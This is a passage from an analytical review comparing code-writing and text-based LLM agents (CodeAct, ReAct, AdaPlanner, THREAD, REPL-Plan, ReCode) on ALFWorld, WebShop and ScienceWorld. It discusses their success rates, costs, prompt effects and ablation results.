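The two strongest models lost 22 to 39 points with CodeAct on ALFWorld and gained 4 and 14 on WebShop. This is surprising, because the structure of the tasks should make code more useful for searching a house than for choosing a product. Yu and colleagues focused on ReCode and do not explain the pattern.

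Results on ScienceWorld are more consistent. CodeAct scores below ReAct with all four models, though the gap is less than a point with Gemini on the seen tasks. The laboratory probably makes string tests harder to write, because its descriptions nest objects inside one another (a cup "containing yellow paint" in a cupboard) and it has about twenty kinds of command. Pouring and mixing also change things in ways that later commands may not be able to undo, so a faulty program can do more damage there than in a kitchen.

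### What the runs cost

Yu and colleagues also report the average cost per task with GPT-4o mini at OpenAI's list prices, without separating cached input from ordinary input. The table gives their figures per thousand tasks.

| Tasks | ReAct | CodeAct | CodeAct's cost relative to ReAct's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen | $10.55 | $5.24 | 0.5 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | $9.76 | $5.92 | 0.6 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | $10.29 | $13.42 | 1.3 |
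| ScienceWorld, unseen | $11.07 | $12.13 | 1.1 |
| WebShop | $3.15 | $24.04 | 7.6 |

On ALFWorld, CodeAct cost less than ReAct and won more games with this model, so the saving is larger per game won. Each win on an unseen game cost about 1.5 cents with ReAct and 0.7 cents with CodeAct. On WebShop, CodeAct cost over seven times as much as ReAct and scored lower.

The data that Yu and colleagues collected for fine-tuning help explain the saving. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 play the 3,553 ALFWorld training games with each design and kept the best 40% of the runs. The kept ReAct runs contain 27,607 model calls, about 19 per game, and the kept CodeAct runs contain 5,049, about 3.6 per game. CodeAct made about four fifths fewer calls, but each was nearly three times as long, so the total number of tokens fell by half. This is close to the saving with GPT-4o mini, although the model is different.

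The WebShop runs in the same data do not show the sevenfold cost. DeepSeek's best CodeAct runs took about 5 calls per purchase against 10 for ReAct, and the two used almost the same number of tokens in total, so shopping through Python does not have to cost more. The extra cost may have come from failed runs, which the filter would have removed from DeepSeek's data, or from a tendency of GPT-4o mini, such as printing whole pages. Yu and colleagues do not report calls or tokens for the GPT-4o mini runs, so both explanations remain possible.

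### Why the winner changes with the model

Chance can't explain the ALFWorld reversal. At a success rate of 85%, a score on 134 games has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two agents' scores has a standard error of about 5. The gaps on the unseen games are 21 points for GPT-4o mini, 22 for Gemini and 28 for DeepSeek, or four to six times that standard error. Qwen2.5-7B's 7-point gain on the same games could be due to chance, as could most of the WebShop differences. With 200 WebShop tasks, the standard error of a difference is at most 4 to 5 points, and only DeepSeek's 14-point gain is clearly larger.

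The prompts are a more likely cause. Yu and colleagues adapted them from earlier work and aimed to show that ReCode beats both baselines. They had no evident reason to favour either baseline over the other, but they also had little reason to tune either one for each model. They report keeping the number of solved examples consistent across methods, but the prompts in their appendix appear to differ. ReAct's ALFWorld prompt contains two solved games, while the CodeAct template, which is used for all the environments, has a place for one. ReAct's WebShop prompt has no place for an example.

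That imbalance would help ReAct on ALFWorld and CodeAct on WebShop, and the Gemini and DeepSeek results fit that pattern. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern on both tests, and Qwen2.5-7B did better with CodeAct even on ALFWorld, so the examples can be only part of the explanation.

Prompt changes that look minor can produce gaps of this size, even when the way the agent acts stays the same. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* ran ReAct on ALFWorld with four models from 2023 and 2024 and varied only the thoughts and examples in the prompt. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 50% when the solved examples included two failed commands. Two other edits helped GPT-4 but hurt Claude Opus. Moving all the thoughts to the start of each example raised GPT-4 to 43.3% and lowered Claude Opus from 56.6% to 50%. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase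 unrelated to the task raised GPT-4 to 36.6% and lowered Claude Opus to 30%.

The harness matters as well as the prompt. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives no ReAct result on ALFWorld for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the model kept writing commands that the game did not recognise and got stuck repeating them. In tests by Yu and colleagues, ReAct with the same model completed 85% of the games. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got stuck in the same way as Gemini. A harness that tolerates small formatting errors, or a prompt example that shows the exact wording of a command, could explain the difference in Gemini's results. If so, a table that records Gemini as failing with text commands would be weak evidence of how well text commands work.

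*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compared JSON tool calls with Python scripts on 14 models released between 2024 and 2026, using 309 tasks from a standard test of tool calling. Eleven of the models did as well or better with Python, gaining 4.3 points on average, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points. Although the prompt told them to use real line breaks, they wrote the two characters `\n` instead, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error. Averaged over all 14 models, Python scored 1.6 points lower than JSON.

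The paper attributes this to a gap in the abilities of older models, and finds that Python does better relative to JSON in newer generations. It rules out the prompt as the cause because GPT-5-nano, a smaller and earlier model than GPT-5.4-mini, wrote its scripts correctly with the same prompt. The interface may also have contributed, because the models had to put the whole script inside a quoted string in a shell command, where a model is most likely to confuse a line break with its escape code. In Yu and colleagues' version of CodeAct, the model writes its program between a pair of tags instead, and GPT-4o mini did well with it on ALFWorld. The test also used stand-in functions that only returned their own arguments, so it measured whether a model could write a correct call, not how well a program handles a closed cabinet or a missing product.

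The RECODE experiments provide good evidence that CodeAct's low ALFWorld scores weren't caused simply by acting through code. Yu and colleagues also tested AdaPlanner, which writes a Python program for the whole task and revises it when the environment's replies don't match the plan. On the unseen games, AdaPlanner completed 85.8% with Gemini and 92.5% with DeepSeek, while CodeAct completed 63.4% and 59.7%. ReCode, which also acts through Python, completed about 95% with both. Both models can evidently do these simulated household tasks by writing programs. Something about CodeAct's prompt, single example or turn-by-turn loop worked poorly for them, but the published results don't show which.

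The ReAct scores, at least, look ordinary. *Reflect before Act* (2025) reports 80% on ALFWorld for its own ReAct baseline, between Yu and colleagues' 64% and 88%. On WebShop it reports a score of 33.6 and a success rate of 29%. That score is oddly low for the success rate, since the fine-tuned agent from the original WebShop paper succeeded about as often (28.7%) but scored 62.4. A score only 4.6 points above the success rate means that failed runs earned almost no partial credit. Many of them probably ended without a purchase, since even a roughly suitable product earns some credit.

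Yu and colleagues report only scores for WebShop, and these are low with both ReAct and CodeAct, from 21 to 44. A higher score may therefore mean that the agent bought something more often, rather than that it chose better products. Either could explain DeepSeek's 14-point gain with CodeAct. A program can search, open a product and buy it in a few calls, which would help an agent that otherwise keeps browsing until its run ends.

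### Coding agents with a single code tool

A later paper, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026), measured the effect of code actions with much stronger models, on a different kind of work. It tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.5, in three versions each. The default version had all the agent's usual tools for reading, searching and editing files, plus a command line. Another had the command line and tools for browsing files, but no editing tools. The code-only version had a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell code in a persistent interpreter.

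The agents worked on 93 computation tasks, such as processing a data file or fitting a model, and 100 bug fixes in real Python projects from the SWE-bench collection. Yang and colleagues ran every combination three times. In the table, they compare the code-only version with whichever of the other two was cheaper on those tasks.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate with code only | Change in cost with code only |
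|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex CLI | +2.5 points | −6.7% (within chance) |
| Bug fixes | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (within chance) |
| Bug fixes | Codex CLI | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate is statistically significant, but costs differ for reasons that depend on the agent. With only the code tool, Claude Code wrote 40% more output on the bug fixes because it had to write each edit as a Python script, and larger edits added more. But most of the added cost came from runs that failed. The code-only version cost 4.1% more on the 49 bug fixes that all three versions usually solved, compared with 14.4% more on the full set.

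Codex cost less on the bug fixes with the code tool because its input tokens fell by a quarter. It made about 18 model calls per task with either set of tools. The 99th-percentile output from its default command tool was at the tool's limit of about 40,000 characters, compared with under 17,000 for the code tool, because the agent's scripts printed only part of what they found. The saving fits the shorter-context explanation, since the number of calls happened to stay almost constant. Yang and colleagues could restrict Codex only by instructing it in the prompt, but it appears to have complied. The logs contain 4 uses of the editing tool in the code-only runs and 344 in the default ones.

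The experiment bears on web and household tasks only indirectly. Every version of the agent could already run code, because a command line accepts scripts. Yang and colleagues were testing whether an agent that can program also needs specialised tools, whereas the ReAct agents on ALFWorld and WebShop cannot program at all. The extra work of turning each file change into a script also has no real counterpart in a simulated house, where wrapping `go to fridge 1` in a Python function call adds only a few tokens.

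Each of these agents runs a recent model in a harness made by the company that trained it, and changing how the agent acts hardly changed its pass rate. Gemini and DeepSeek complete a quarter to two fifths fewer ALFWorld games with CodeAct, and this drop is therefore more plausibly caused by a poor fit between model and prompt than by anything inherent in code.

Yang and colleagues' breakdown of cost would be worth repeating on WebShop. An average over all runs combines the cost of successful purchases with the cost of long, failed runs, and the failed runs could account for most of CodeAct's $24 per thousand tasks. Comparing the two agents only on instructions that both completed would show how much of the sevenfold difference comes from writing programs and how much from programs that never reached the right product.

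## Agents that combine code with splitting the task into parts

AdaPlanner and ReCode are the Python-writing agents that did well on ALFWorld with the two models that struggled with CodeAct. Both extend the plain cycle of writing a program, reading its output and writing the next one. An AdaPlanner program checks its own progress and stops when a check fails. A ReCode agent splits the task and gives each part to a sub-call. Two earlier agents, THREAD and REPL-Plan, also split tasks this way, THREAD mostly in text and REPL-Plan in a full Python interpreter. Each of the four has completed more than 90% of ALFWorld's unseen games with at least one model.

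### A whole program that checks itself

In *AdaPlanner* (2023), Sun, Zhuang and colleagues had the model write one Python function for the whole task before the agent takes any action. To put clean lettuce on the dining table, for example, the function ranks the receptacles by how likely they are to hold lettuce, visits them in that order until lettuce turns up, takes it, cleans it at the sink and puts it on the table. Each step ends with an assertion, a line that stops the program with an error message if a condition is false. The step that takes the lettuce looks roughly like this:

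```python
if start_from <= 3:
    name = "lettuce " + ask("What number is the lettuce? " + reply)
    agent.take(name, place)
    assert agent.holding == name, "Step 3 failed. " + agent.report()
```

The function `ask` sends one question to the model in a separate call and returns the answer. The program uses it for steps where a string test would be clumsy, such as reading an object's number or ranking the receptacles.

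If the assertion fails, `report` adds the agent's location, the object it is holding and its last three commands with their replies. The model reads this message, writes a corrected version of the whole function and sets `start_from` to the step at which the new version should begin. The variables from the first attempt remain available, so the agent continues in the same game without repeating the search. In Sun and colleagues' example, the first plan went straight from finding the lettuce to cleaning it, without picking it up or going to a sink. The corrected plan did both and resumed at step 3. The Act agent in the ReAct paper made a similar mistake with its knife and never recovered.

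On ALFWorld, AdaPlanner averaged 6.4 of these repairs and 2.8 uses of `ask` per game. Including the call that writes the original program, that makes about ten model calls for an average of 15.6 commands, and each repair rewrites the full function. AdaPlanner therefore saves far fewer calls than it would if a single program completed the whole task.

With GPT-3, AdaPlanner completed 91.8% of the unseen ALFWorld games and ReAct 61.9%. With gpt-3.5-turbo, they completed 80.6% and 47.8%. AdaPlanner's prompt had one solved example per task type, half as many as ReAct's. AdaPlanner can also store its own successful programs and use them as examples in later tasks, which a plain ReAct agent can't do.

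Sun and colleagues then tested how much the code mattered by rewriting the solved examples as plans and actions in ordinary language. On ALFWorld, success fell from 81% to 46%, about ReAct's level with the same model. On MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web tasks such as filling in a login form, it fell from 93% to 66%. This is strong evidence that the program helped, but weaker evidence that the Python format itself did, because an agent without a program also has no loops, stored variables or assertions.

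Writing the whole program in advance works well in ALFWorld, where the model can predict the form of every reply. It is riskier for shopping tasks. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, AdaPlanner with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.7 on WebShop, against 39.7 for ReAct. But with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 it scored 29.2 and 36.7, one slightly above ReAct's score and the other well above it.

### Splitting the task in text

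Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *THREAD*, treat the model's output as a thread that can pause while another thread does part of its work. The method is a short recursive function:

```
THREAD(context, text):
    repeat:
        text = text + the model's next token, given context + text
        if the text now starts a child:
            result = THREAD(passed(text), empty text)
            text = text + returned(result)
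        else if the text now ends the thread:
            return text
```

`passed` selects what the child receives from the parent, and `returned` selects what the parent gets back. In ALFWorld and WebShop, `passed` keeps only the last line of the parent's text, and `returned` keeps only what the child prints at the end. Every thread also receives the same solved examples.

Suppose the task is to wash a bowl and put it on the countertop. The main thread writes a line about finding a bowl, then pauses. A child thread reads that line and can start further threads to check particular places. These threads send text commands to the house one at a time and read each reply. When the child reports that it has the bowl, the main thread moves on to washing it. If the child reports that the search failed, the main thread can try again. The replies from the search never enter the main thread's context.

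The model in THREAD can use code to store a value in a variable, such as the list of attributes a shopper wants, and the harness fills in the value when it passes a line to a child. But the model can't write loops, and each command needs its own model call. THREAD is therefore close to a control for agents that both split tasks and write full programs.

With GPT-3.5, THREAD completed 95.5% of the unseen ALFWorld games, compared with 53.7% for ReAct. On the pick-two tasks, where stored variables should help most, THREAD completed 16 of 17 games and ReAct completed 6. With GPT-4, THREAD completed 98.5% of all the games and ReAct 87.3%, which narrowed the gap from 42 points to 11.

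The prompts that produced these results contained solved examples of the same task type as the test game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* attributes ReAct's original success to this match. Schroeder and colleagues also tried one set of examples for all six types. GPT-3.5 again completed 95.5% of games, so THREAD's success with that model doesn't depend on matching the examples to the task type. The match mattered more for smaller models, with Llama-3-8b falling from 71.6% to 49.3% and CodeLlama-7b from 91.0% to 61.9%.

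CodeLlama-7b is a version of Llama-2-7b with further training on code. With THREAD and the matching examples, Llama-2-7b completed 22.4% of the games and CodeLlama-7b completed 91.0%. With ReAct, they completed 12.7% and 23.1%. THREAD's prompts contain variables and print statements, which apparently suit a model trained on code, even though the agent sends its commands as text. Comparing THREAD with a code agent may therefore understate how much familiarity with code helps.

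A drawback of this design is that every thread processes the solved examples again. *ReCAP* (2025), a later recursive agent also tested on ALFWorld, avoids this duplication. It keeps the prompt within a fixed size and puts important parts of the plan back into it, so the agent doesn't lose track of the overall goal when older text drops out.

### Starting a sub-call with an undefined function

In REPL-Plan, the model works in a persistent interpreter, writing one statement or block at a time and seeing the output before it writes the next. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, Python raises a `NameError`. Most harnesses would show this to the model as a bug. Liu and colleagues use it to start a sub-call:

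1. The interpreter stops at the undefined function, for example `check_requirements`.
2. The harness looks for an existing child REPL with that name. If it finds none, it asks the model to write a task description, based on the function's name and the parent's history.
3. The child starts with its own prompt and its own variables. It calls `get_args()` to fetch the values that the parent put between the function's brackets.
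4. The child writes code of its own. It can act in the house or shop and start further children.
5. The child calls `answer(value)`, which passes the value back to the parent. The parent's code then continues as if the function had always existed.

Splitting the task into parts lets the model write the main program first and work out the parts later. The program can also use a part to make judgements that are hard to express as a string test.

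In Liu and colleagues' version, once the child exists, the harness returns to a saved state and reruns the interrupted code. This would repeat commands the code has already sent, so the harness stores their replies and returns those instead. It also distinguishes deliberate sub-calls from forgotten variables. The harness starts a child if the code calls `get_max_price()`, but if the code compares a price with an undefined `max_price`, it reports an error, and the model can define the variable in its next line.

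When the program calls the same child agent again, the agent continues from its earlier history. Its answers are more consistent because it can see how it handled the previous case.

### Buying a microphone with REPL-Plan

Liu and colleagues include a log of one WebShop purchase. The shopper wants a noise-cancelling Cosycost USB microphone for less than $70. The main REPL stores the request in one variable and its three attributes in another, then calls `generate_query`. That function isn't defined there, so a child REPL starts, reads the request and returns the search phrase "noise cancelling cosycost usb microphone". The main REPL searches for that phrase and gets three results, priced at $32.99, $34.59 and $49.24.

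Next it calls `filter_ids_by_price`. The child prints the page, and the model types each product's price into a dictionary by hand. A line of Python then keeps the products below 70 dollars, which is all three. A further child, `select_best_product`, compares them with a loop like this one (the names are shortened):

```python
points = {}
for item in shortlist:
    act("click[" + item + "]")
    points[item] = check_requirements(request, wanted)
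    act("click[< Prev]")
```

Each pass through the loop opens a product page and calls `check_requirements`. That child prints the page and goes through the attributes in comments, much as a ReAct agent would in a thought. It gives the Cosycost microphone three points. The other two products, noise-cancelling headsets of another brand, get one point each because the model does not count a headset as a USB microphone. The Python code then selects the product with the highest score, and another child opens its page, finds no options to choose and buys it.

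The purchase takes nine actions in the shop, but the log contains about fifty statements. In the shorter examples that Liu and colleagues trace, the model writes each statement or loop in a separate call. If it does the same here, REPL-Plan needs around fifty model calls for a purchase that a text agent could make in nine, plus its thoughts. Checking each product page alone takes about five calls. Any gain REPL-Plan makes on WebShop therefore doesn't come from making fewer calls. Liu and colleagues list efficiency among its limitations and suggest that the harness could turn sub-tasks that don't need the model's judgement into ordinary code.

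### REPL-Plan's results

On ALFWorld, with the GPT-3.5-instruct model, REPL-Plan completed 130 of the 134 unseen games (97.0%), THREAD completed 128 (95.5%) and ReAct completed 72 (53.7%). REPL-Plan's lead over ReAct is large, but its two-game lead over THREAD could easily be due to chance, since the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The scores for the other agents match those in the THREAD paper to the decimal, which suggests that Liu and colleagues reused them.

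On WebShop, they varied the number of results that the shop displays per page and the number of products that the agent considers.

| Results per page | Model | Agent | Products considered | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | GPT-3.5-instruct | ReAct | 3 | 37% | 59.5 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5-instruct | THREAD | 3 | 49% | 76.3 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5-instruct | REPL-Plan | 3 | 47% | 74.2 |
| 10 | GPT-4o mini | THREAD | 3 | 21% | 42.1 |
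| 10 | GPT-4o mini | REPL-Plan | 3 | 37% | 69.9 |
| 10 | GPT-4o mini | REPL-Plan | 20 | 52% | 77.1 |

With three results per page, THREAD did slightly better than REPL-Plan, but a two-point gap would be smaller than one standard error even on all 500 test goals. The result fits the expectation that code adds little when the agent only has to compare three products.

With ten results per page, REPL-Plan beat THREAD by 16 points, but a problem unrelated to the shop held THREAD back. GPT-4o mini kept writing the marker that opens a new prompt, which sent THREAD into an endless loop. THREAD reached 21% after Liu and colleagues changed the harness to request the text again whenever the marker appeared, adding a warning not to write it if it came back. They think the GPT-4o models follow the pattern of solved examples less strictly than GPT-3.5-instruct does. If so, part of the gap comes from a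 mismatch between the model and THREAD's prompt. A similar mismatch probably lowered CodeAct's ALFWorld scores with Gemini and DeepSeek.

The last two rows give a more controlled comparison, because the agent, the model and the shop stay the same. REPL-Plan's success rate rose from 37% to 52% when it searched twice and chose among twenty products instead of three. Liu and colleagues tried the same strategy with THREAD, which again looped forever. Opening and leaving twenty products takes forty clicks, or fewer if the price filter removes some products, so the strategy depends on the shop not enforcing the usual limit of 15 actions.

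### Building the plan out of unfinished functions

ReCode, Yu and colleagues' own agent, also starts sub-calls from functions that don't exist yet. It treats the whole task as one such function, `solve(instruction, observation)`, and has the model replace it with code. That code can contain commands, ordinary Python and further unfinished functions, called placeholders. The harness runs the code line by line. When it reaches a placeholder, it pauses and has the model write the code for that function:

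```python
def recode(placeholder):
    block = model(placeholder, variables)
    for line in block:
        if is_placeholder(line):
            recode(line)
        else:
            execute(line)

recode("solve(instruction, observation)")
```

The harness works depth-first, finishing everything inside one placeholder before it goes on to the next line of the plan. The model can therefore write the code for a later part after seeing the results of the earlier parts. AdaPlanner writes its initial plan without these results, although it can use them later when it repairs the plan. If the code for a placeholder fails, the harness sends the model the same placeholder with Python's error message and requests a new version. It also limits the nesting to ten levels to prevent endless splitting.

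At each step, the model's prompt contains the solved examples, the placeholder it has to replace and the current variables with their values. It doesn't include the earlier commands, their replies or the rest of the plan. All parts of the plan share one set of variables, whereas a child in REPL-Plan has its own and keeps a history of its code. To use a reply in a later call, a ReCode agent must store it in a variable, as in `obs = run("go to cabinet 1")`.

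Yu and colleagues trace a game in which the agent has to put two alarm clocks in a dresser. The first model call replaces `solve` with a plan that looks roughly like this:

```python
target, kind, places = declare_init_vars(instruction, observation)
clock = find_and_take(kind, places)
put_in(clock, target)
places = update_places(places, target)
clock = find_and_take_again(kind, places)
put_in_again(clock, target)
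```

None of these functions exists yet. When the harness reaches `declare_init_vars`, the model replaces it with code that sets the target to `dresser 1` and lists the eleven places in the room. For `find_and_take`, the model writes a loop much like the apple search described earlier, with a line that extracts the object's number from the reply. Running the loop, the agent visits the bed and then the desk, where it finds several alarm clocks and takes number 3. It then runs the code for `put_in` to carry the clock to the dresser.

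The model then shortens the list of places to start at the desk and leave out the dresser, so that it doesn't search the bed again or take back the first clock. The second search finds clock 2 on the desk immediately. In a pick-two task like this one, keeping the list in a variable lets the model skip places it has already searched. This saves little here, but it would save twenty visits if there were twenty drawers between the bed and the desk.

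ReCode makes seven model calls in this game, one for the plan and one for each of its six parts, to issue about nine commands, so it hardly reduces the number of calls on a short search. The model also writes the search loop twice, because Yu and colleagues' prompt forbids it to define reusable functions.

ReCode relies heavily on the solved examples in its prompt. Yu and colleagues give it separate examples for each type of ALFWorld task. The cooling example includes a complete search loop that opens closed receptacles, finds the object's number and takes the object. The loop in the alarm-clock game matches it almost line for line. The comparison with ReAct isn't obviously unfair, because ReAct's prompt also contains solved games of the matching type, but those games each show only one route through one kitchen, while the search loop works in any kitchen.

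ReCode's prompt also forbids the model from placing an unfinished function inside a loop or a condition, so the model can't write a loop like REPL-Plan's, which opens each product and has a sub-call judge it. In the WebShop example, the agent instead searches for a perfume, picks one product from the titles and prices on the results page, and opens it to decide whether to buy.

### ReCode's scores and costs

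Yu and colleagues compared ReCode with ReAct, CodeAct, AdaPlanner and *ADaPT* (2024), a text-based agent that splits a sub-task further only when the model fails to carry it out. The table gives ReCode's average reward times 100, with the best score among the other four agents in brackets.

| Tasks | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen | 83.6 (AdaPlanner 75.0) | 90.0 (ReAct 85.7) | 95.7 (ReAct 90.7) |
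| ALFWorld, unseen | 96.3 (AdaPlanner 92.5) | 96.3 (AdaPlanner 85.8) | 94.8 (AdaPlanner 92.5) |
| WebShop | 40.0 (ADaPT 32.8) | 46.6 (CodeAct 43.7) | 55.1 (AdaPlanner 36.7) |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 42.8 (ReAct 47.0) | 54.4 (ADaPT 37.8) | 50.2 (ReAct 68.5) |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 41.2 (ReAct 38.9) | 43.8 (AdaPlanner 33.3) | 50.2 (ReAct 61.8) |

ReCode has the highest score in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and no other agent is consistently second. On the unseen ALFWorld games, it led AdaPlanner by five games with GPT-4o mini and by three with DeepSeek, leads small enough to be due to chance. Its 14-game lead with Gemini and its 18-point lead on WebShop with DeepSeek are too large to be explained by chance.

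ReAct won on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1, by 18 points on the seen tasks and 12 on the unseen ones. It also won with GPT-4o mini on the seen tasks. This may be because ReCode hides the history. Its plans in ScienceWorld were 5.6 levels deep on average, compared with 1.9 in ALFWorld and 4.0 in WebShop, so a detail from an early reply has to pass through more levels, and it does so only if the model stored it in variables. A text agent has the whole history in its context, and DeepSeek's ReAct scores on ScienceWorld were far higher than those of the other two models.

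ReCode was also the cheapest agent whose cost Yu and colleagues report. As before, the figures are for GPT-4o mini at list prices.

| Tasks | ReCode, per thousand tasks | Share of ReAct's cost |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen | $2.11 | 20% |
| ALFWorld, unseen | $1.99 | 20% |
| ScienceWorld, seen | $1.91 | 19% |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | $2.23 | 20% |
| WebShop | $1.19 | 38% |

A win on an unseen ALFWorld game cost about 0.2 cents with ReCode, compared with 0.7 for CodeAct and 1.5 for ReAct. In the ALFWorld runs that Yu and colleagues collected from DeepSeek and kept for fine-tuning, ReCode made about 4.5 model calls per game and CodeAct made 3.6, but ReCode's calls were only about 40% as long. ReCode therefore used half as many tokens in total, not counting the solved examples. It was cheaper than CodeAct because its context was shorter, and cheaper than ReAct because it made fewer calls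 than ReAct's 19 or so per game.

ReCode has a low cost on WebShop, but its example opens one product and then decides whether to buy it, so the agent reads few pages. Its score of 40.0 with GPT-4o mini is the best in that comparison, while REPL-Plan scored 77.1 with the same model when it considered twenty products. The two studies used different prompts and versions of the shop, so the gap doesn't measure the agents alone. It still suggests that keeping cost low and searching thoroughly are different goals on this benchmark.

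### How much of the credit belongs to code

The THREAD and REPL-Plan papers together report results for several agents on GPT-3.5, so readers can compare the agents' features with their scores.

| Agent | Loops in code | Sub-calls | Reuses solutions from earlier tasks | ALFWorld | WebShop, three results per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | no | no | no | 53.7% | 37% |
| ADaPT | no | yes | no | 82.1% | 44% |
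| AdaPlanner | yes | single questions | yes | 82.8% | no result |
| THREAD | no | yes | no | 95.5% | 49% |
| REPL-Plan | yes | yes | possibly | 97.0% | 47% |

THREAD scores 42 points higher than ReAct on ALFWorld without using loops. REPL-Plan adds loops, full use of variables and recovery from coding errors, and scores 1.5 points higher than THREAD on ALFWorld but two points lower on WebShop. When the agents are compared in this order, nearly all the gain seems to come from splitting the task and keeping each prompt short. Loops and checks can also produce a large gain, since AdaPlanner used them to score 29 points higher than ReAct, and its only sub-calls were single questions. Code and task splitting each seem to fix much of what goes wrong in a long text-only run, so once one of them has brought an agent to 95%, the other can add very little. The small difference between THREAD and REPL-Plan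 therefore shows only that an agent that already splits these tasks well doesn't need much more code, not that code is useless on them.

The last row says "possibly" because Liu and colleagues' paper is ambiguous. They list REPL-Plan among the agents that don't carry information from one test task to the next, but they also describe its pool of child REPLs as coming from solved examples and earlier task executions. If children from earlier test tasks stay in the pool, REPL-Plan has a form of memory that THREAD lacks.

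Splitting a task doesn't guarantee a gain either. Schroeder and colleagues report 82.1% on ALFWorld for ADaPT with GPT-3.5. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ADaPT completed 41% of the unseen games with GPT-4o mini, 74% with Gemini and 32% with DeepSeek, and ReAct did better with all three models. DeepSeek is much more capable than GPT-3.5, so the 50-point gap between their scores almost certainly comes from how the two groups set up the agent. Results that favour code may also depend on the setup.

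ReCode and CodeAct both write Python, but on the unseen games ReCode scored 33 points higher with Gemini and 35 points higher with DeepSeek. Since both agents use code actions, those alone can't explain the gap. It could come from ReCode's sub-calls, its short prompts or its ready-made search loops, but the comparison changes all three at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Written lessons from earlier games can also raise the scores of agents that write code. In *AutoManual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) have a planner act in ALFWorld by writing one block of Python per turn. They chose this over AdaPlanner's single function because a complete function is hard to adjust after feedback. The agent first plays 36 training games, six of each type, once each. After each game, another model call reviews the run and updates a list of rules, such as a procedure that worked or an error to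 avoid. A final step turns the rules into a manual. With this manual in its prompt, the planner completed 97.4% of the test games with GPT-4-turbo and 86.2% with GPT-3.5-turbo. The manual may account for much of this result, since text agents that Zhu, Hu and colleagues gave written advice from earlier games reached 96% to 98%.

The solved examples also contain a strategy, which can matter as much as the format. REPL-Plan's WebShop examples show the model how to remove the products that cost too much, open the rest, count how many requirements each one meets and buy the one that meets the most. An agent that follows this procedure should do better than one that buys the first plausible product, whether it acts in Python or in text. THREAD, which issued its clicks as text commands, also chose among the first three products. It succeeded on 49% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 47% for REPL-Plan.

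## Experiments that remove or add one part

THREAD and REPL-Plan differ in several ways, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of any one feature. An ablation gives better evidence because it changes only one part of an agent. Liu and colleagues tested REPL-Plan without its sub-calls. Other researchers gave a simpler agent an extra feature, such as several commands per call or a check on each action.

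### REPL-Plan without its sub-calls

Liu and colleagues tested four versions of REPL-Plan on 25 WebShop tasks, with three results per page. The first was the full agent. The second had no child REPLs, so the model made the whole purchase in one interpreter and every page it printed stayed in one growing history. The other two kept the child REPLs but used a flawed solved example, one with bugs added and one without `check_requirements`, the sub-task that scores each product.

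| Version | GPT-3.5-instruct | GPT-4o mini | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REPL-Plan | 13 of 25 (52%) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 24 of 50 |
| Bugs in the solved example | 13 (52%) | 10 (40%) | 23 |
| No child REPLs | 6 (24%) | 5 (20%) | 11 |
| One sub-task missing from the example | 7 (28%) | 4 (16%) | 11 |

Without sub-calls, the agent lost more than half of its successful purchases with either model, but the sample was only 25 tasks. The fall from 52% to 24% with one model has a standard error of 13 points, so a 95% interval for the true fall runs from about 2 points to 54. For the fall from 44% to 20% with the other model, the interval runs from just below zero to 49. Pooling the two models gives a fall of 26 points with a standard error of about 9, if the runs are independent. Sub-calls therefore very probably help REPL-Plan on WebShop, but the gain could plausibly be as small as 10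 points or as large as 40.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the history, which fills up with code and printed pages until the model can no longer handle it. If they are right, removing the child REPLs took away both the division into parts and the short prompts that came with it. They didn't test a single interpreter with old pages deleted from the prompt, which would have separated the two effects.

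The paper describes the stripped-down agent, which uses no sub-calls, as a version of ReAct that uses code. With GPT-3.5-instruct, it succeeded on 24% of the tasks, compared with 37% for ReAct in the paper's main WebShop results with the same model and the same three results per page. With so few tasks, the gap could be due to chance, but this experiment gives no sign that code without sub-calls improves on plain text commands.

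### Bugs and gaps in the solved examples

Liu and colleagues introduced two kinds of bugs. They put the shopper's request in double quotes without escaping any quotes inside it, which breaks the program when the request contains a double quote, as in 12" amplifier. They also deleted the definitions of variables that the code uses later. The agent copied these mistakes, read Python's error message and usually fixed the line. In one run, it fixed the error in a request for a 20"x20" pillow cover by putting the request in single quotes.

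The bugs reduced the number of tasks solved by one out of 50. A sample this small could easily miss a true drop of 10 or 15 percentage points, but the logs show the agent making repairs. REPL-Plan writes one statement at a time, so it can repair a bug by rewriting one line, whereas AdaPlanner rewrites its whole function. The experiment doesn't test the effect of the error messages, since every version of the agent received them.

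Leaving out `check_requirements` hurt performance far more. When the program called the missing function, the model had to generate both the description of the sub-task and the code for it, and it got this right in about half of the trials. Liu and colleagues show three of the failures. In one, the model checked the shopper's requirements against a made-up list of words, such as "curly" and "silk". In another, it tested whether the words of the request appeared in the request itself, so any product would have received full marks. In the third, it treated the task as choosing the best product, tried to read a variable that only the parent had, and got stuck in a loop.

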